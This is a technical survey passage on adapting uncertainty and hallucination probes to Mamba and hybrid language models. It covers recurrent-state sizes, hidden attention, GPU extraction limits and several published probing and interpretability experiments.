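| What one saves from Falcon Mamba 7B | Size |
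|---|---|
| Hidden state, one token, one layer | 8 KB |
| Recurrent state, one layer, after the last token | 262 KB |
| Recurrent states, all layers, after the last token | 17 MB |
| Hidden states, 8,192 tokens, one layer | 67 MB |
| Recurrent state, one layer, after each of 8,192 tokens | 2.1 GB |
| Recurrent states, all layers, after each of 8,192 tokens | 137 GB |

After 32 tokens, the hidden states saved from one layer take up as much space as that layer's recurrent state, and after that they take up more.

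The gap in size between the hidden state and the recurrent state is wider in some other models. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) trained a transformer, a Mamba model and a Mamba-2 model, each with 8 billion parameters and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. The Mamba-2 model's recurrent state has 128 numbers per channel, or 1,048,576 per layer. A logistic regression on a hidden state would have 4,096 weights in any of the three models, but one on a single layer's recurrent state in the Mamba-2 model would have over a million. Someone with a few hundred labelled answers would almost certainly need to compress the recurrent state first.

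In one test, *Lost in State Space* (Wagh and Singh, 2026) compressed the state by averaging the numbers within each channel, which leaves one number per channel. The states (1, 3) and (3, 1) from the earlier example would both become 2, so a probe couldn't tell them apart. Poor results from a probe on such averages therefore don't show that the full state lacks the information.

Published dimensions also need checking. Wagh and Singh report that their model, Mamba-130M, has 2,048 channels. A configuration file on Hugging Face derived from the same model lists 1,536, twice the hidden state's 768 numbers, which is the ratio in Gu and Dao's usual design.

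### Which designs keep their inputs

The table applies this to the methods described earlier.

| Method | Pure Mamba model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, semantic entropy probe, soft-target probe | same input | same input |
| EigenScore | same input | same input |
| Internal Confidence | same input, but early layers may mislead | same input |
| Trajectory probe | needs a new definition of a layer's write | can use feed-forward blocks where they exist |
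| RAUQ | no attention weights | attention layers only |
| ICR Probe | projections but no attention weights | complete input in attention layers only |

Hidden-state probes need only be refitted for a state-space model, as they would be for any new model. Paulo and colleagues applied seven kinds of linear probe to the residual stream of a Mamba model, just as they did with a transformer. EigenScore compares the hidden states of sampled answers, so it needs only those states and a choice of layer.

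Layer numbers do not carry over directly from transformers to Mamba models. Two Mamba blocks have about as many parameters as one transformer layer, so Falcon Mamba has 64 layers where a transformer of similar size might have 32. Someone moving a probe from layer 16 of such a transformer should probably start near layer 32, at the same fraction of the depth, and then test the layers around it.

A probe may not be equally accurate on a transformer and on Mamba, even if it takes the same type of input from both. In a transformer, every layer can attend to any earlier token within its attention range. In Mamba, information from tokens beyond the reach of the convolutions can get to the last token only through the recurrent states. If those states lose a detail from a long document, the later hidden states can't contain it. The model may then give a wrong answer, and a probe could detect the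 error only if the loss left some trace, such as signs of a guess.

Internal Confidence applies the unembedding matrix to hidden states at every layer. The Mamba models that Paulo and colleagues tested use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so their earliest hidden states mostly decode to the input token itself, which is little evidence of whether the model can answer the question. This may have little effect on the score, because Internal Confidence gives most of its weight to late layers. Falcon Mamba uses separate embedding and unembedding matrices.

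The trajectory probe follows the feed-forward writes f(l) from layer to layer, but a Mamba block has no separate feed-forward part. Gu and Dao merged it with the state-space part, describing the result as a gated feed-forward block with an added convolution and recurrence. The simplest replacement for f(l) is the whole write m(l), the difference between successive hidden states. All the probe's length and angle formulas still work, but the running total becomes h(l) − h(0), whereas the original left out attention. The features no longer separate what the layer computed at this token from what it brought in from earlier tokens, so the transformer results may not hold for Mamba.

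A finer split is possible. Substituting the first line of the recurrence into the second gives

y(t) = C(t)A(t)s(t−1) + [C(t)B(t) + D(t)]x(t)

The first term comes from memory and the second from the current input. At the third token of the example, they are 2 × 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.64 and (1.6 + 0.5) × 1 = 2.10, which add up to 2.74. The gate and output projection preserve the sum, so m(l) splits exactly into two vectors, and a trajectory probe could follow the second vector. That vector would still not be a pure feed-forward signal, because the convolution has already mixed a few earlier tokens into x(t).

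Other recurrent designs, such as RWKV, avoid the problem. RWKV also carries a fixed-size state, but it has a separate "channel mix" block, which Paulo and colleagues compare to a transformer's feed-forward block. A trajectory probe could read that block's output directly.

Methods that use attention maps lose more, because a pure Mamba model has none. RAUQ cannot run on such a model without a substitute for the attention weights. ICR Probe keeps half of its input, because it can still project each layer's update onto the tokens' hidden states. Its less accurate version, which uses equal weights in place of the attention map, could run unchanged.

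### Hidden attention

One possible replacement for the missing maps comes from Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*. Expanding the recurrence shows how much each earlier input contributes to each output. Leaving out the D(t)x(t) term, the output at token i is a weighted sum of x(1), …, x(i), and the weight on x(j) is

α(i, j) = C(i) A(i) A(i−1) … A(j+1) B(j)

For i = j there are no A terms. In words, token j enters the memory through B(j), fades at each later step, and reaches the output through C(i). The three-token example gives these weights:

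| | on x(1) | on x(2) | on x(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 0.50 | | |
| Output 2 | −0.45 | −0.10 | |
| Output 3 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 1.60 |

As a check, 0.18 × 4 + 0.04 × (−2) + 1.60 × 1 = 2.24, which is the part of y(3) that came from the memory.

This table has the same shape as an attention map but differs in ways that matter for uncertainty methods. Mamba doesn't apply a softmax to it, so weights can be negative or greater than 1, and a row need not add up to 1. The map also leaves out the gate and the convolution. Each channel in each layer has its own map, so Falcon Mamba, with 8,192 channels in each of 64 layers, has 524,288 maps, compared with 1,152 in Qwen3-8B. Storing all of Falcon Mamba's maps in full for an 8,192-token text would take about 70 TB at two bytes per number.

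RAUQ needs only the weight on the previous token, which is much cheaper to compute:

α(i, i−1) = C(i)A(i)B(i−1)

But RAUQ multiplies its running confidence by that weight, so a value of −0.45 would make no sense. Taking absolute values and dividing by the row's total would turn the second row into 0.82 and 0.18, but this requires the whole row again. It is also unclear which of the 8,192 channels in a layer to use. Ali and colleagues average over channels in one of their explanation methods, but in transformers, averaging over heads hid RAUQ's signal almost completely.

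In transformers, the attention heads that RAUQ selects tend to put less weight on the previous token when the model writes something false. The algebra behind Mamba's hidden attention doesn't imply that its channels do the same. The convolution also gives each Mamba block another way to use the previous token, so a low hidden-attention weight doesn't mean the block didn't use it.

Ali and colleagues presented their explanation methods for image models and used the maps to show which parts of an input mattered, not to detect errors. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) extends the idea to other recurrent designs. Researchers could therefore try hidden attention as an input for RAUQ or ICR Probe, but they would have to develop and test a new method to use it.

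### Why fast code does not save the recurrent state

Hidden states pass from one layer to the next through the GPU's main memory, so software can copy them there. Recurrent states are harder to read. A GPU has a large main memory and a much smaller, faster memory on the chip. Gu and Dao's *scan kernel*, the GPU program that runs the recurrence, takes advantage of this:

1. It loads the layer's inputs and the parameters of the recurrence from main memory into the fast memory.
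2. It computes A(t) and B(t) there and runs the recurrence over all the tokens.
3. It multiplies each state by C(t) and writes only the outputs back to main memory.

The kernel holds the states briefly in fast memory and never saves them. Writing them out would mean moving N times as much data, where N is the size of each channel's state (16 in Falcon Mamba). Gu and Dao estimate that avoiding this makes the scan 20 to 40 times faster. Training needs the states again to compute gradients, but even then their code recomputes them instead of storing them.

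The kernel also doesn't have to process the tokens one by one, because it can combine two steps into one before computing the state they start from. In the example, step 2 multiplies the state by 0.9 and subtracts 0.2, and step 3 multiplies by 0.2 and adds 0.8. Together they multiply by 0.18 and add 0.76. Applied to s(1) = 2, the combined step gives s(3) = 1.12 without first computing s(2). The GPU can combine many such pairs at once, but a Python hook cannot interrupt the process to copy s(2).

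The state after the last processed token is easy to get, because the model needs it to continue the text. According to the documentation of MindNLP, a port of the Transformers library, Mamba can optionally return a hidden state for every layer and token. Its cache holds the latest recurrent state and the stored inputs for the convolution. A probe that reads the recurrent state at the end of the prompt therefore needs no new kernel. During generation, the user can copy the cache after each step. As with hidden states, the final cache does not include the answer's last token.

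For states in the middle of a finished text, a researcher has a few options:

- **Stop and continue.** Run the text up to the token of interest, copy the cache, and carry on from there. Wagh and Singh carried the cache across blocks of 32 tokens in this way. It works well for a few positions.
- **Use a slower loop.** Run the recurrence in ordinary Python code and save s(t) at each step.
- **Change the kernel.** Make it write out the states at chosen tokens, which preserves most of the speed but requires GPU programming.

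Without the fast kernel, the slow loop took Wagh and Singh about 80 minutes for each pass through a set of more than 400,000 question pairs, and they dropped their full comparison of methods on that set. But the loop is useful for checking faster code. Wang and Reid compared the loop with faster code for Mamba-1 and found that the results agreed to about 0.0000016.

None of this affects an ordinary probe on hidden states, but saving many hidden states reduces one of Mamba's advantages. Zuo and colleagues point out that processing a prompt in small chunks lets a state-space model handle very long texts without using more memory. A probe that reads only the last token's hidden state keeps this advantage, because the software can discard the earlier states. If a probe uses every token's hidden state, the software must store them all or process them as they arrive.

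### Extraction from hybrid models in vLLM

Hybrids complicate extraction because an inference engine must manage two kinds of memory. SGLang, another engine, keeps them in separate pools and, according to PyTorch, reserves key-value cache for each token but one Mamba state for each request.

vLLM's extraction system, as Schmitt-Ulms describes it, relies on the per-token kind. Hidden states from a hybrid fit this layout, but its recurrent states don't, because each one replaces the last.

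In May 2026, vLLM merged pull request 39949, which concerns hidden-state extraction from hybrid models. In earlier versions, extraction may not work on a hybrid even if it works on a transformer. vLLM's documentation gives examples only for Qwen3-8B, a transformer, and doesn't list the hybrids it supports. The output file has no field for recurrent states.

vLLM does handle recurrent states for another purpose. vLLM (2026) describes support, from version 0.20.0, for splitting a hybrid's work between machines, so that one can process the prompt and another can write the answer. The second machine needs the recurrent states and the stored convolution inputs as well as the key-value cache, so vLLM has code to send them. A developer could probably adapt that code to save the recurrent states at the end of a prompt, but states at every token would still require a different scan kernel.

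Before training a probe on a hybrid, it is worth running a short text through both vLLM and Transformers and comparing the extracted arrays at one state-space layer and one attention layer. The comparison would catch a failure to add m(l) to the stream or a difference in layer numbering. In Nemotron 3.5, each attention, state-space or mixture-of-experts block is a separate layer, while in a standard transformer an attention block and a feed-forward block together form one layer.

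## Experiments on reading state-space and hybrid models

As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published a test of a dedicated uncertainty or hallucination probe on Mamba, RWKV or a hybrid model. Researchers have instead looked for other information inside these models, such as the right answer to a question the model was fine-tuned to get wrong. These experiments show whether a simple method can pick up signals in the hidden and recurrent states, but not how well an uncertainty score built on those signals would work.

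### Probes for suppressed knowledge

In 2024, Paulo and colleagues ran the closest experiment to an uncertainty probe on a pure state-space model. They fine-tuned Mamba 2.8B to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and wrongly when it contained "Bob". They made eleven such models, each for a different task with two possible answers, and did the same with BTLM-3B, a transformer pretrained on the same dataset. They then trained linear probes on the residual stream using only easy questions with "Alice", and tested them on hard questions with "Bob". A probe that had only learned to predict the model's output would do badly on this test, because the models were fine-tuned to answer the "Bob" questions wrongly.

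AUROC in this experiment measures how well the probe recovers the right answer. These are averages over the eleven tasks:

| Probe | Mamba 2.8B | BTLM-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between class averages | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression on pairs of opposite answers | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Contrast-consistent search (no labels) | 0.71 | 0.70 |
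| Contrastive clustering (no labels) | 0.71 | 0.68 |

The paper's main table gives 0.52 for the transformer in the third row, but the per-task scores in the appendix average 0.71. The score for the last task alone is 0.52, so the main table probably contains a copying error. With the corrected figure, Mamba leads by 1 to 7 points on every method. That lead is too small to conclude that Mamba is easier to read, since the fine-tuning may have worked better on one model than on the other.

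The averages also hide large differences between tasks. For the logistic regression probe on Mamba, the appendix allows a comparison with the model's own output on the same kind of hard question:

| Task | Probe, "Bob" prompts | Output, "Bob" prompts | Output, "Alice" prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| Addition | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| Subtraction | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.91 |
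| Capitals | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Modular addition | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The probe succeeded most clearly on the questions about authors, where it found the right answer even though Mamba's output pointed to the wrong one most of the time. On capitals, the probe had little to recover because the fine-tuned model kept answering hard questions correctly even for "Bob". On modular addition, the model did poorly for "Alice" too, so its hidden states probably never contained the answer. The subtraction result is more worrying because the model could do the hard problems, but a probe trained on easy ones was barely better than chance.

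In most ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong answer to a trivia question, the model doesn't have the right answer stored, so a probe has to detect the lack of knowledge instead of the answer. Paulo and colleagues' second detector is slightly closer to doing this. It collects the probe's outputs from all layers, measures how far they are from their usual pattern on easy "Alice" questions, and flags unusual cases. It distinguished hard "Bob" prompts from hard "Alice" prompts with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.82 on Mamba, depending on the probe, and 0.81 to 0.85 on the transformer.

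### The tuned lens and steering

In the same paper, Paulo and colleagues tried two other techniques from transformer research. The *tuned lens* fits one linear map (plus a constant) per layer to turn a middle hidden state into a next-token prediction. On three sizes of Mamba and on RWKV-v4 3B, these predictions improved steadily with depth. At every layer they were better than those from the *logit lens*, which applies the unembedding matrix to the hidden state directly. Mamba's middle layers gave worse predictions than those of Pythia, a transformer, at the same relative depth. The researchers suspect the cause is Mamba's shared embedding and unembedding matrix.

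*Steering* changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its residual stream. The vector is the average hidden state for answers that show a behaviour minus the average for answers that don't. Steering worked only moderately well. It changed the probability of the chosen behaviour by at most 0.15 on Mamba and 0.2 on BTLM, and several behaviours, such as refusing requests, hardly changed on either model. RWKV-v5 7B responded less than Llama 2 7B but more consistently.

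Steering also worked through the recurrent state. *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2025; conference version) reports that changing the recurrent state and the residual stream together had slightly more effect than changing either alone, but less than the sum of the two separate effects. A likely reason is that a change to the residual stream also reaches the recurrent state at the next layer. The paper leaves training truthfulness probes on the recurrent state for future work.

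### A recurrent state that seemed empty

Wagh and Singh did train probes on the recurrent state, in the small model Mamba-130M. Their main test used CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as acceptable or unacceptable English. They kept the model's weights fixed, ran each sentence through it, and trained a small neural network on one of three inputs:

- the final recurrent state, averaged down to one number per channel;
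- the model's output vector of 768 numbers at the end of each block of 32 tokens;
- the average of those output vectors over all the tokens.

The table gives the *Matthews correlation* for CoLA, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions unrelated to the labels. It gives accuracy for SST-2, a set of short texts labelled as positive or negative. The last column shows how closely the vectors for different sentences in a third dataset point in the same direction. RoBERTa is a transformer of about the same size.

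| Input to the probe | CoLA, Matthews correlation | SST-2, accuracy | Average cosine between sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final recurrent state, averaged | 0.000 | 79.0% | 0.9992 |
| Output at the end of each block | 0.246 | 80.5% | 0.9999 |
| Average of token outputs | 0.253 | 84.4% | 0.9966 |
| RoBERTa, average of token outputs | 0.475 | 87.7% | 0.9839 |

The zero is exact because the probe on the recurrent state labeled all 1,043 test sentences acceptable in all three training runs. Its accuracy is still 69%, since 721 of the sentences are acceptable, but its predictions don't distinguish them from the unacceptable ones.

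Wagh and Singh attribute the probe's poor performance to the geometry of the recurrent states. In a separate sample of 1,000 sentence pairs, the average cosine similarity between two states was 0.9999, an angle of less than one degree. They argue that the probe therefore received nearly the same input every time and had nothing to learn from.

The paper's own results fit this explanation badly. SST-2 has about as many positive texts as negative ones, so a probe with a constant input would score near 50%. The same readout of the recurrent state scored 79.0%, although in a single run. In the table above, the outputs at the ends of blocks were at least as parallel as the recurrent states, yet they reached 0.246 on CoLA.

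Nearly parallel vectors can also be easy to separate. Suppose the state is (10, 5.1) for an acceptable sentence and (10, 4.9) for an unacceptable one. The cosine between them is 0.9999, but a probe with weights (0, 10) and b = −50 gives 1 for the first and −1 for the second. The large shared part, (10, 5), adds 50 to each weighted sum, and b cancels it.

Finding such weights by gradient descent may still be hard when the differences are tiny relative to the shared part. The usual remedy is to subtract each coordinate's average over the training set and divide by its standard deviation. Wagh and Singh's probe normalises each vector only by its own average and spread, which leaves the shared direction in place.

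Averaging within each channel could also have removed whatever distinguished the sentences. That might hurt CoLA more than SST-2, because acceptability depends on how the words fit together, while a single word often reveals sentiment. Padding is another possible cause. Wagh and Singh describe states drifting in a common direction "after 128 tokens", but CoLA sentences are mostly short, so the final state may have followed a long run of padding tokens. For the block outputs, they stopped at the last real token, but they mention no such step for the final state.

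Whatever the cause, the token outputs worked with no special treatment, which makes them the easier input for an uncertainty probe on Mamba.

### Decoding concepts from the recurrent state

In September 2026, Wang and Reid read far more from the recurrent state by keeping all of it. Their prompts require an intermediate concept that the text never names. For a prompt about what lies across the northern border of the US state that contains the Space Needle, Mamba-2 outputs "Canada", and the intermediate concept is "Seattle".

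To look for such concepts they used the *Jacobian lens*, which other researchers had developed for transformers. For the recurrent state it works like this:

1. Run 1,000 passages of ordinary text through the model. At each layer, calculate how a small change in each number of the recurrent state would change the final layer's hidden states, both at the current token and at later ones.
2. Average these effects over all the tokens and passages. The result is one matrix J for each layer.
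3. On a new prompt, multiply the recurrent state s by J. The product Js has the same length and coordinates as a final hidden state.
4. Apply the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix to Js, and rank the vocabulary by the resulting scores. If "Seattle" comes near the top, the lens has decoded it.

Hidden states have their own matrices, fitted in the same way. The matrices depend only on the model and the passages, so nobody has to label concepts.

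Suppose a model has a recurrent state of three numbers, hidden states of two, and a vocabulary in which "Seattle" has the unembedding row (1, 0) and "Boston" has (0, 1). If the matrix J has rows (1, 2, 0) and (2, −1, 1) and the recurrent state s is (1, 2, 0), then Js = (5, 0), which ranks "Seattle" first. If the hidden state multiplied by its own matrix gives (30, 40), that vector ranks "Boston" first. The sum of the two vectors, (35, 40), also ranks "Boston" first, because the hidden-state vector is much longer. Wang and Reid's normalised joint readout scales each vector to length 1 before adding them, which gives (1, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 0.8) and ranks "Seattle" first.

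The score for a concept depends on its best rank at any layer. First place scores 1, tenth place about 0.5, and anything beyond the hundredth place 0. The paper calls the average an AUC, but it isn't the AUROC of an uncertainty score, and 0.5 does not mean guessing. For Mamba-2 with 2.7 billion parameters, the results were:

| Task | Hidden states, Jacobian lens | Hidden states, best of three lenses | Recurrent states | Both, normalised |
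|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with two steps | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 |
| Multilingual | 0.362 | 0.449 | 0.615 | 0.647 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.666 | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.049 | 0.101 | 0.114 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 |
| Typing errors | 0.303 | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 |

The recurrent state scored highest on all six kinds of task, but the size of its lead depends on the lens used to read the residual stream. On order of operations, where the intermediate concept is a partial result of a calculation, the recurrent state scored 0.795 and one lens scored 0.460. The tuned lens scored 0.666 on the same residual stream, which cuts the lead from 0.335 to 0.129. Poetry scores were low for every method, and shuffling the numbers in the recurrent state before decoding still gave 0.049, about half the unshuffled score.

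Wang and Reid ran the same comparison on Mamba-1 and on two versions of Mamba-3. The joint readout in this table is the plain sum, without normalisation:

| Model | Tasks where the recurrent state beat the hidden state | Tasks where the joint readout beat the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 2.8B | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Mamba-3 1.5B, standard | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
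| Mamba-3 1.5B, multi-input | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

The first column slightly favors the recurrent state, because Wang and Reid fitted more than one lens for it and used the best result on each task. All the models are also small by current standards.

These scores measure what one fixed linear map can decode. A probe trained on labels learns its own directions and could decode more from either source, so the hidden states may still contain the concepts that the fixed map missed. The results still make the recurrent state a reasonable second input for an uncertainty probe, especially as the two sources complement each other.

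The recurrent state and the residual stream differed on the Space Needle prompt. At layer 28 of Mamba-2, "Seattle" ranked first in the recurrent state from the end of the word "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" dropped out of the top 100 at every layer while the model processed the words about the northern border, then came back at the last token. A probe on the last token's hidden state would have missed nothing here, but a probe on a token in the middle of the question might have missed "Seattle". On a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, "May" appeared in the residual stream near the end but never in the recurrent state.

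Wang and Reid also gave the models lists of 80 words and counted how many earlier words appeared among the lens's top five guesses. The average was 7.5 words for the recurrent states of Mamba-1, 6.7 for Mamba-2 and 5.9 for the standard Mamba-3, compared with 2.1 for the residual stream of Pythia 2.8B. This is weak evidence of which model retains more, because Pythia can still access all 80 words through attention. The results suggest that a Mamba model's recurrent state is a good place to look for earlier content.

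### Readable signals and causes

A concept decoded from a model may play no part in producing its answer. Wang and Reid tested this on Mamba-2 by removing up to ten of the strongest lens directions from the recurrent state at each token and at each layer in the middle half of the model. All 37 previously correct answers stayed correct, so either the model had the same information elsewhere or it did not need those directions. The recurrent state can still influence the output, because pushing it towards a chosen word put that word among the five most probable next tokens in 258 of 335 trials.

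Jiang and Zhang (2026) examined the same problem in more detail in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*. Mamba-2 groups its channels into heads, and the channels in a head share one step size, which controls how much of the memory the current token overwrites. Some heads take unusually large steps at the marker that opens a text and at line breaks. Jiang and Zhang call this the *state sink*, by analogy with the attention sink in transformers, which tend to put a lot of attention on the first token.

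It would be natural to assume that these heads are the part of the model that handles the start of a text. In the 2.7B model, about 5% of heads respond specifically to the opening marker. A second selection rule, based on the highest activations, picked 254 heads and shared only 13 with the first set. Jiang and Zhang silenced each set and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token, compared with silencing the same number of random heads:

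| Heads silenced in Mamba-2 2.7B | Extra loss just after the start of a text | Extra loss when predicting a line break |
|---|---|---|
| First set | 1.70 | 6.79 |
| Second set | 2.40 | 7.34 |
| First set without the shared heads | 0.82 | 6.58 |
| Second set without the shared heads | −0.16 | 1.68 |

The loss is in nats, and an increase of one nat means that the probability of the correct token falls by a factor of 2.7 on average. Two almost separate sets of heads had effects of similar size. Just after the start of a text, the second set's effect came from the 13 heads that both sets share. For line breaks, each set still had an effect without the shared heads.

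The step size used to select the first set of heads also mattered very little. In the 1.3B and 2.7B models, changing the step size while leaving the heads active changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, whereas silencing the same heads' outputs changed it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. The comparison is slightly uneven because the step-size intervention removed only the part that depends on the input and left a learned constant in place. With the first set silenced, the 2.7B model failed all 30 trials of finding a fact in a 1,024-token text, but it passed all 30 with a random set of the same size silenced.

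In Mamba-1, where each channel has its own step size, the signal and the effect corresponded much more closely. Jiang and Zhang think that sharing one step size across a head spreads the work over overlapping sets of heads, but their experiments don't isolate step-size sharing from other differences between the models.

An uncertainty probe can use a by-product of the computation that accompanies errors without causing them. But changing the components the probe reads may then fail to repair the errors. The probe could also be less accurate on unfamiliar questions if the by-product accompanies errors only on questions like those in the training data.

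### Hybrid models

The hybrid model Wang and Reid tested, Nemotron 3.5, has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them per token. Adding the recurrent states to the hidden states improved decoding on four of the six tasks, fewer than in any of the pure Mamba models. This may be partly because the lens did not read the key-value cache of Nemotron's attention layers. If the model works out "Seattle" at the word "Needle", a later attention layer can retrieve it from the cache when the answer is due, so neither the recurrent state nor the hidden state at the current token has to contain it before then.

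Someone with white-box access can largely avoid this problem. An attention layer computes its keys and values from the hidden states that enter it, so a probe has access to the information in the cache if it reads those hidden states at every token, but not if it reads only the last token.

The lens may also suit Nemotron poorly. On hidden states, it beat the much simpler logit lens on only one task. The recurrent state still strongly affects the output. When Wang and Reid inserted a concept into this state and prompted the model to name it, the right word was the most probable next token in 93 of 99 trials. Inserting concepts into the residual stream never worked.

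The nearest thing to a direct test of a correctness probe comes from *S0 Tuning* (2026), which concerns the Qwen3.5 hybrids. Most of their layers are a recurrent type called Gated DeltaNet. According to *TinyCeNN-LM* (2026), the 0.8B version uses full attention in six of its 24 layers. *S0 Tuning* used the programming problems of HumanEval and compared two inputs for a logistic regression, both taken at the last token of the prompt:

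| Input | Best layer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent state | 18 | 0.93 |
| Hidden state | 23 | 0.90 |

*Principal component analysis*, which keeps the directions in which the training examples vary most, reduced both inputs to 64 numbers. In the two smallest Qwen3.5 models, this shrinks about 262,000 numbers per recurrent layer to 64. The good result suggests that this kind of compression preserves much more than averaging within channels does.

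*S0 Tuning* describes the target as "task-relevant information". If the label was whether the model's program passed the tests, this was effectively an uncertainty probe on a hybrid model, and it worked well with either input. If the label was some property of the problem, the result is only further evidence that the states are readable.

The difference between 0.93 and 0.90 would be weak evidence in either case. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so an AUROC near 0.9 has a standard error of at least 0.025, about the size of the gap. Picking the best of many layers also tends to inflate both scores. The same protocol would be a proper test if it used a few thousand questions, labeled each answer as right or wrong, and compared the results with a score from token probabilities.
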